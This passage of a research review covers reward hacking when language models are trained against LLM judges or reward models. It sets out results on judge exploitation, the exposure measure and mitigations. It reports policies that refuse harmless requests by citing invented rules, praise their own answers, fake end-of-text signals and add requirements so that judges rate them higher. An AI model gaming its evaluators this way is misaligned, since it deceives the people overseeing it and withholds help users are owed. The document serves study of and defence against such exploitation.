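| Rubric scores (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rates from comparisons | 46.3 | 50.6 |

The policy trained on one overall score improved and then lost all its gains, while the policy trained on win rates kept improving. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores become less useful as the policy learns to satisfy the easiest criteria, because its answers then all score about the same on them, but they don't show that this caused the decline.

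Dr. GRPO partly tests the explanation that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The policy trained with it didn't decline, so the division may well have contributed to the fall under GRPO. However, that policy finished 13 points below the one trained on win rates, so something else must account for most of the advantage of comparisons. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats answer length. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, where it also had no KL penalty, it averaged 52.9, slightly below GRPO's 54.8.

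GDPO, which uses no comparisons, matched the policy trained on win rates. It normalises the scores for each criterion separately within the group before combining them, so a criterion with a wide spread of scores can't dominate the others. Scores may therefore fail partly because of how training combines them. This result didn't fully hold in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, where GDPO averaged 55.6 and training on win rates averaged 61.8.

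Differences of a few points mean little here because each result comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues also tried ten tournament designs, in which the judge picked winners from small groups of answers over several rounds. The designs' final scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. One design fell from 52.3 to 47.8 between the two measurements, so a relative reward evidently doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Comparing every pair is also slow: the first 600 steps took 88.6 hours, compared with 11.5 for scoring.

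### Evidence from creative writing

The creative-writing policy that Jia and colleagues trained on pairwise verdicts, described earlier, wrote answers averaging 1,292 in length, and its needless explanation or praise of its own work averaged 58. The averages were 1,872 and 417 for a policy trained on a scalar reward, and 1,251 and 125 for a model trained only on example answers. The policy trained on pairwise verdicts therefore kept roughly normal lengths and explained itself less than usual.

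This is the most direct evidence that training on comparisons can reduce exploitation in text. But the reward models and training algorithms also differed, and the pairwise judge wrote a critique before its verdict, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from comparing answers. *UniCreative* (2026) cites resistance to verbosity as a reason for using a pairwise judge, and bases part of its case on the work of Jia and colleagues.

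*Writing-RL* (2025) compares each of the policy's answers with a high-quality reference answer and always puts the policy's answer second, where the judge is less likely to favour it. This is meant to make winning harder, but like the slot bonuses discussed earlier, the handicap is the same for every answer, so it doesn't favour better writing over a trick. The high-quality reference is probably more useful, because it gives the policy something to beat after it has overtaken its starting model.

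### What depends on the judge, and what on the objective?

The way the judge works determines which answers win. If showing it two answers together makes it prefer the assertive one, training on win rates, ranks or a Nash equilibrium will favour assertiveness, unless another answer wins by more. The training objective determines how strongly training responds to each win. It can speed up learning, limit the effect of an extreme score and perhaps delay a drift towards some flaw, but it still rewards undeserved wins in the same way as deserved ones.

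Comparisons still suit this kind of training because a policy's answers to one prompt are usually similar, so the judge has to detect small differences. If a judge gives all eight answers a 5, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt. If it gives one of them a 6, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible, even if it was barely above the cutoff between the two scores. Comparisons can rank all eight answers. But a judge that detects small improvements will also detect small changes in tone, and training can't use one without the other. P3O's lead over its reward-based version, PRPO, is consistent with this explanation, though the two also used different networks.

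A developer who trains on comparisons could have a judge score the final answers individually as a check that takes little compute. If the policy has gained 20 points in comparisons but almost nothing in scores, its answers may have improved in ways the scores are too coarse to detect, or they may just sound more confident. Someone should read the answers before crediting the policy with the gain.

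## Does a stronger judge stop the exploitation?

A stronger judge usually delays or limits exploitation, but it doesn't reliably stop it. In the most detailed experiment on this question, policies learned to deceive both the judge that trained them and a far larger model whose verdicts the researchers had treated as correct. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict this. A better predictor may be how often the starting policy already triggers each of the judge's mistakes.

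### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' proxy-and-gold experiment with LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores.

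Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reason first. They began by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

The researchers used the judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. By default, they used no KL penalty. They instructed the judges to treat an answer as very poor if it seemed crafted to win a high score. During training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

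With non-reasoning judges, the result was much like Gao's. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose for a time and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, but the gold score collapsed each time.

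With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On a chart, this looks like a policy that has learned to give good answers.

The answers were useless. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add text made to look like a favourable assessment of the refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, even adding rules against this specific trick, but the trick still worked.

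The trick also worked on a different judge in a different kind of test. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

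The reasoning judges might be worse for a developer than the non-reasoning ones, even though they were a success when measured by gold score alone. When a policy exploits a non-reasoning judge, an outside evaluator can detect the decline, and the developer can go back to an earlier version of the policy. With the reasoning judges, two outside evaluators gave the policy good scores, and only reading its answers revealed the problem.

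### The same experiment with comparisons

Liu and colleagues then repeated the study with judges that compare two answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the gold judge's choices, with and without reasoning, and trained the Llama policy on each version. Fine-tuning raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge on test pairs from 79.8% to 90.0%, and the reasoning judge's from 85.0% to 94.8%.

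As in Pref-GRPO, each answer's reward was the share of the others in its group that it beat, which amounts to self-play. The average reward is therefore always one half, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o. (They write that the average is zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean.)

The results followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge kept improving by that judge's scores but did badly by the gold judge's. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with both, again by deceiving them. The table compares its Arena-Hard-V2 scores with those of the earlier policy. The last two columns omit the benchmark's usual style correction.

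| Training judge | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| 8B, compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

With the correction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model roughly tied with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on both sets of prompts.

Its answers contained repeated self-praise and false signals that the text had ended. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that they happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark down the other answer for missing them. Because this last trick lowers the other answer's rating, it may help explain why this policy did so much better on the hard prompts, since Arena-Hard-V2 also compares answers. But the two training judges also differed in size, so this is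 only a guess.

The study tested only one policy and one size of judge, because training took about six times as long as it does with scores. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of self-play against an LLM judge over a long run, and self-play gave no visible protection. The trick is stable for the same reason as the padding described in the second section.

It also casts some doubt on the large gains that Shen and colleagues' policies made on benchmarks that compare answers. Nobody has shown that those policies deceived the judge, but the gains can't rule it out.

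*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from the training of an actual model. Its developers also used GRPO with a judge that compares answers, here against a fixed reference answer for each prompt. In their first attempt, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. In the second, quality levelled off early. In the final attempt, the model's rating on the developers' own evaluation rose throughout training. That evaluation predicted a 56.5% win rate against another model, GLM 5.2, and the win rate with human raters was 56.3%. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, and agreement with human raters is much better evidence of that than another LLM's approval would be.

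### Why did agreement with the gold judge predict so little?

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each scoring judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Among the variants in the table, one judge received a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. Others learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning.

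| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Collapses |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapses |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Collapses |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, while one with nearly the lowest did not. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate shorter reasoning, about 200 tokens instead of 980. Its agreement was 86.0, the same as for the 8-billion-parameter judge that hadn't imitated the gold judge, but the gold judge rated the policies it produced as stronger.

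One problem is that the test answers came from a pool of ordinary language models, so the judge could get them all right and still be easy to exploit. A flaw that shows up in one answer in 10,000 has only a 7% chance of appearing among 738 examples. But the policy writes at least 1.2 million answers over 1,200 training steps, so it would run into the flaw about 120 times even if training did nothing to make it more common.

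Agreement with the gold judge also can't reveal mistakes that both judges make, so a policy could learn to exploit both at once. This may be what happened with the reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to train a policy that the gold judge rates highly. But imitating that reasoning may instead have given the smaller judge the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that exploited one also exploited the other. Judges that hadn't imitated the reasoning would have had different weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that some of these weaknesses are common among LLMs in any case.

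### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

Other experiments found that a less accurate judge can be more useful in training, even without such dramatic deception. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, either with a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, was less accurate with ratings in all four settings. Yet policies trained on its ratings beat those trained on its verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, as scored by the larger gpt-oss-120b. Ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

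The same problem can make a larger judge less useful than a smaller one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test set but gave nearly identical high rewards to all the answers in each group examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and produced a better policy, as evaluated by GPT-4o.

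Studies also disagree somewhat about whether reasoning helps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reason did better on fixed tests, but that policies trained with judges that answer immediately usually reached a higher peak. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges led to much higher gold scores, but their highest scores came from deceptive answers and so are weak evidence of which judge would have trained the more helpful policy.

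Test accuracy is more informative when optimisation is mild. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its new benchmark for reward models strongly predicted how well a model chose the best of several answers. This method, best-of-n sampling, can pick only from what the starting policy already writes, so the answers stay fairly close to those in an ordinary test set. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

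### How much does size help?

A larger judge helps, but how much depends on the model family. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right without reasoning first. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the results for wrong solutions from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

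| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | After 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge was clearly harder to fool. But OLMo 2 7B ended up slightly easier to fool than Qwen's 3-billion-parameter judge, even though it is more than twice the size and started at about the same rate.

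In Wang's study, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start tended to be fooled less at the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across twelve combinations of policy and judge. Wang measured that ability on the policies' own solutions, which may be why it was a better predictor than agreement was in Liu and colleagues' study.

The judges' approval rose, but the maths did not clearly improve. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any combination, and with the weaker judges it fell, in one case from 33% to 2%. The lack of progress may be partly due to the policies. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

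In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with more capable models. A policy based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to exploit a smaller Gemini judge on competition-style maths, and did so faster when the researchers weakened the judge further.

A stronger judge brought in after training may not help much. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write solutions to maths problems, judge them and train on its own verdicts. The share of solutions it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the instructions kept the model from reasoning at length. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family that played no part in training accepted 57% of the wrong solutions at the start and 77% at the end. Judges from the Llama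 and Gemma families also accepted more.

The judge could have caught these mistakes. When Zhou asked the same 4-billion-parameter model to solve the problems with full reasoning, it got 93% right. When it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only about 1% of wrong solutions. A more capable judge is therefore safer only if its instructions make it use that capability, and having it answer first works only for questions with a definite answer.

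### Which flaw does the policy find?

Any judge has many flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. To be reinforced, a bad answer has to occur during training and the judge has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these conditions into a number called exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

The policy writes N answers in each training step. A share p of them follow a given bad pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of the answers following that pattern. Exposure, N × p × f, is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure before training would take hold first.

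They tested this on maths problems, using judges that compared the policy's answer with a correct one. They chose 14 patterns that earlier research had found could fool such judges, including a lone punctuation mark and a bare claim that the answer is right. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they added them to its fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and rotated the rates between runs. This let them vary how often a pattern appeared without changing how easily it fooled the judge.

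A pattern counted as exploited once the share of the policy's test answers that were wrong, contained the pattern and were accepted by the judge was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in 6 of them, and the one that the policy wrote most often was first in 2.

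Six further runs had only two planted patterns each. In one of them, the policy started with

- pattern A in 2.46% of its answers, accepted 69% of the time
- pattern B in 0.66% of its answers, accepted 86% of the time

At 256 answers per step, this gives A an exposure of about 4.3 and B about 1.5. The policy exploited A first, at step 40, even though B would look more worrying in a test of the judge alone. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded their predictions before training.

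B still took over later in that run. Once most of the policy's answers use A, the average acceptance rate rises towards A's own. The judge accepts B more often than that, so B becomes more common as long as the policy still writes it. Exposure therefore predicts which exploit takes over first, but not necessarily which one dominates at the end.

The judges' general accuracy did not predict exploitation. All six judges measured were between 93% and 99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on the hard problems in all three runs, while the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also more likely to accept some of the patterns.

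Exploitation also depended on the difficulty of the problems, occurring only on those that the starting policy rarely solved. On these, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted trick scored higher than most answers in its group and got a large advantage. On easier problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and an accepted trick got an advantage only about 40% as large.

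Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with open-ended tasks. They gave a judge an artificial preference for one feature at a time, always with the same bonus. In an instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, but didn't begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise until step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones. The words may therefore have become more common as the policy's answers improved, before it learned to exploit the bonus.

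Planting the patterns limits what the exposure result can show. The 14 patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. All the evidence also comes from one small policy and from judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers. The policy without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but that run contained only 76,800 answers. Liu and colleagues' runs contained at least 16 times as many, enough to come across much rarer patterns.

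An audit of the starting policy would also miss tricks the policy can't yet perform. The deceptive refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment combined several elements, which the policy may have put together gradually, so the full pattern could have had almost no exposure at the start.

### What would exposure mean in a game?

Nobody has tested exposure in a preference game, so what follows is reasoning from the definitions. A judge that compares answers doesn't accept or reject them, so f has to become a win rate against the answers that the opponent currently gives. In self-play, a pattern spreads only if it wins more than half the time, so a natural replacement for exposure is

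p × (w − 1/2)

where w is the pattern's win rate against the policy's current answers. Lyu and colleagues tried a similar correction for their own judges, subtracting the average acceptance rate and dividing by the spread of the rewards. It picked the first pattern equally well, and was somewhat better than plain exposure at separating exploited patterns from the rest.

Unlike an acceptance rate, w changes as the policy changes. Suppose that pattern X beats ordinary answers 70% of the time, pattern Y beats them 85% of the time, and X beats Y 60% of the time. The starting policy writes X in 2.5% of its answers and Y in 0.7%. The scores are

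- X: 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.0050
- Y: 0.007 × 0.35 = 0.0025

so X should spread first under GRPO. With a judge that accepted X 70% of the time and Y 85% of the time, Y could take over later, as B did in the experiment. In the game it can't, because by then most of its opponents are X, and it loses to X. If Y beat X instead, it could take over, and a third pattern that beat Y but lost to X could start a cycle.

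Testing the judge before training would therefore take more work. For 14 patterns, a developer would need the win rate of each against ordinary answers and against the other 13, which adds 91 pairs. The results would also depend on the policy, because a pattern that easily beats a weak policy's answers may lose to a stronger policy's.

How quickly a rare pattern spreads also depends on the training method. GRPO reinforces a pattern each time the policy writes it, so a rare one spreads slowly at first. Under the idealised rule behind SPPO, rarity doesn't slow the growth of a pattern's odds. With a step size of 1, Y overtakes X after 11 rounds because it beats ordinary answers by more. X beats Y, so it regains the lead after 21 rounds, once Y answers are common enough. Real SPPO training samples only a few answers to each prompt, so rarity would still matter, but probably less than exposure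 suggests.

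## Which changes to training reduce exploitation, and at what cost?

Several changes to training reduce exploitation, but nobody has shown that any of them stops it. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits good changes as well as bad ones. New labels, adversarial training and penalties for specific tricks can change which answers win, but they require extra labels or computation and still miss some errors. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on scalar reward models, so any estimate of how well the defences work in a preference game is partly guesswork.

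### Pulling self-play back towards the reference policy

SPPO, which trains on PairRM's verdicts without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, was still improving in length-controlled win rate when Wu and colleagues stopped after three rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and kept going for nine rounds. These are some of their AlpacaEval results:

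| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaks in round three. By round six it has fallen only about a point, which could be sampling error on 805 prompts, but by round eight it is lower than it was after round one. Between rounds three and nine, the policy's answers grow by two thirds and its raw win rate falls slightly, even though the judge tends to favour longer answers.

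Tang, Yoon and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimisation of PairRM. That is plausible, but some of the decline could be ordinary overfitting. They split the prompts into three sets and used one per round, so the later rounds presumably reused prompts.

Their remedy adds one term to SPPO's loss:

average over y from π_t of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)]² + λ R(π, μ)

R measures how far the new policy π is from the reference policy μ, and λ sets its weight. They tried several measures, including two versions of KL divergence:

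- Reverse KL, the usual penalty, is the average of log(π(y) / μ(y)) over the policy's answers. It is large when the policy gives answers that the reference almost never gives.
- Forward KL is the average of log(μ(y) / π(y)) over the reference's answers. It is large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference often gives.

Suppose the policy gives a new kind of answer 10% of the time, the reference gives it once in a million, and nothing else changes. The reverse KL is about 1.06 and the forward KL is about 0.11. If the policy instead drops the shorter half of the reference's answers, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is infinite.

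Forward KL therefore helps preserve short answers, which fits the results. On Mistral, a stronger forward-KL term made answers shorter but lowered the raw win rate. A stronger reverse-KL term raised the raw win rate and made answers longer. Mixing the two worked best on Mistral, and reverse KL alone worked best on the other two models. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three rounds.

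| Starting model | SPPO | With the best penalty | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53% | 35.44% | +6% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.77% | 43.66% | +21% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.54% | 51.83% | −1% |

The gain on Gemma is small enough to be noise. On LLaMA, forward KL alone shortened answers by up to 6%, but its win rate was about 2 points below SPPO's.

### Did the penalty reduce exploitation?

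The higher win rates don't settle whether the penalty reduced exploitation, because LLM judges score all three of the study's main benchmarks (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench). PairRM also preferred the penalised Mistral policy to SPPO's in 57% of comparisons. If the penalty had worked by stopping the policy from exploiting PairRM, PairRM should probably have scored it lower. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, scored the two almost equally overall, at 0.719 for the penalised policy and 0.716 for SPPO's, but the penalised policy scored slightly lower on honesty and helpfulness.

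The loss itself suggests that something else is going on. Tang, Yoon and colleagues estimate reverse KL from squared log ratios on the policy's own answers. If each answer's probability could change independently, the loss would be smallest when

log(π(y) / μ(y)) = [log(π_t(y) / μ(y)) + η(P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)] / (1 + λ)

If an answer wins 60% of the time in every round, its log ratio to the reference grows by 0.1η per round under SPPO and reaches 0.3η after three. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the value used for Mistral and LLaMA, it reaches only 0.14η after three rounds and can never pass 0.2η. The penalised policy should therefore have changed less than half as much. But the penalised LLaMA model gave longer answers than its SPPO counterpart, and PairRM rated the penalised Mistral model higher than its SPPO counterpart. The penalty may have made the optimisation more stable, in which case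 the policy could have got better at scoring well with both PairRM and the evaluators.

The penalised Mistral policies gave more varied answers to the same prompt, which was the one clear benefit that doesn't depend on a judge. The penalty takes little compute but needs tuning. The researchers tuned its type and strength for each model but kept SPPO at its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the penalty.

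A KL penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation can also prevent learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under one of the prompts tested. A heavier penalty suppressed the exploitation, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the collapse.

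### Penalising tricks as they appear

Another approach is to watch what the policy is doing and penalise its bad habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. It keeps the ordinary reward model and updates a list of penalties every five training steps:

1. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, with labels showing which ones training is reinforcing.
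2. It looks for an undesirable habit in the reinforced answers and writes a rule against it. The habit has to appear in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A second pass discards the rule if an existing one already covers the habit. Each update adds at most one rule.
4. A smaller LLM judge checks every new answer against all the rules, and each broken rule costs the answer 0.5 points of reward.
5. A rule comes off the list when none of the sampled answers breaks it any more.

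The reward is r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of rules broken). The updates happen in the background, so training doesn't have to stop.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. Each task had its own Bradley-Terry reward model and an outside benchmark.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Late reward-model score |
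|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the training signal was lower and results elsewhere were better, as one would hope. Quality still fell after its peak, but only a bit over a third as far as without them.

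GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores might have favoured responses for lacking the habits its penalties targeted. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the gap late in training was almost the same (0.46 points, against 0.45 with GLM), which makes this less of a concern.

Many of the habits were repetitive. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic". More than 90% of the late counselling replies broke at least one of the 20 rules that Dynalize had found. These replies broke over four rules on average, compared with fewer than two when penalties were used. Most of the improvement was in how natural the replies sounded, which rose by 1.14 points, compared with 0.19 for clinical accuracy.

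The method needs an extra judge call for every answer, and it can act only on habits that are already visible. The "Okay" habit spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty covered it. A policy could also learn to fool the judge that checks the rules, as deceptive refusals fooled a judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Baldo and colleagues didn't test pairwise oracles. In principle the idea carries over easily. If h(y) is the number of rules that y breaks, the payoff becomes

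P(y beats y′) − λ h(y) + λ h(y′)

and the game remains constant-sum. In the earlier example with plain and padded answers, padding keeps a 10-point advantage however common it becomes. A penalty above 0.1 for padding would reverse that advantage, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far it takes the policy. Developers would have to choose λ again, though, because 0.5 is half the entire range of a win rate.

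### Collecting new labels

When an oracle has never seen the policy's current answers, a more direct fix is to label some of those answers and retrain the oracle. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers, proxy reward models with 70 million, and a policy with 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled pairs of those answers, and they trained a new proxy and then a new policy.

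In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank, with most of the improvement coming in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained under every method tried.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. This gives the proxy four times as much data by the end, and more data reduces overoptimisation by itself. However, proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first round's proxy, so it matters that the labels cover the current policy's answers.

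The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. Returning to the original model was safest, though it discards the previous round's progress. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the model couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

SPPO also starts each round from the last policy, and it has no new labels to help it recover. The same frozen PairRM judges the new answers in every round, so more rounds give the policy more chances to find PairRM's errors without correcting any of them.

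New labels could be especially useful for a pairwise oracle. In the earlier example of a dataset with few lists, only about nine of 92,820 comparisons were between two lists. If half of the policy's answers are now lists, 1,000 new pairs of its answers would include about 250 of these comparisons. Wolf and colleagues used scalar models, so their results don't show how large the benefit would be.

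Retraining the reward model on known exploits seems to help less. Baldo and colleagues took the habits that Dynalize had found in counselling replies and built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of them and the rejected reply had at least one. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so examples. The policy trained against it exploited it as well, mostly through different habits. The preferred replies also had to score well under the old reward model, so the new pairs did little to correct errors unrelated to the known habits.

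The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator trained together can converge on a new form of hacking that is harder to detect. It also concludes that a system needs human preference data to avoid exploiting its own reward signal.

### Searching for the oracle's errors

Developers can also look for an oracle's errors before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model rates above average and a second rates very low. They keep about 1,000 answers on which the models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an ordinary answer. They then mark the ordinary answer as better and retrain on these pairs. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

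The attacks exposed errors in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. In a small test with human judges, 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the reward model.

Policies trained on the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

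The method also depends on the two models disagreeing, so it can miss an answer that both overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Developers cannot treat every disagreement as a sign of a bad answer, because the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on adversarial ones.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models tended to drift less from their starting point and still beat policies trained on the ordinary model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the reward model's internal activity while a second policy searches for exploits. A detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, so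 it may not need to be trained on every exploit in advance.

All of this work used models that score one answer at a time. P3O, described earlier, applies a similar idea to a game by adjusting the preference model against the policy during training.

### What do several oracles fix?

Training on the combined output of several reward models removes errors that only some of them make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) built 25 reward models for each task and size by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

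Groups of five models with different pretraining worked better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. When a single model chose the best of several summaries, its choices beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons. The rate rose to 87.3% with a group that differed only in fine-tuning and 90% with one that differed in pretraining. Reinforcement learning with the groups that differed in pretraining also led to the fewest declines in quality. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and running them all during training adds to that.

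The groups still failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the data showed no preference for them. Yet after training with a group of five models, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the data favoured longer ones only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move the policy towards answers unlike those in the data, and that the models all make the same mistake on such answers.

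The same reasoning applies to preference models. Suppose four of them give a padded answer a 40% chance of beating a plain one, and a fifth gives it 80%. Their average is 48%, so the plain answer wins. If all five give it 60%, the average is also 60% and the padded answer still wins.

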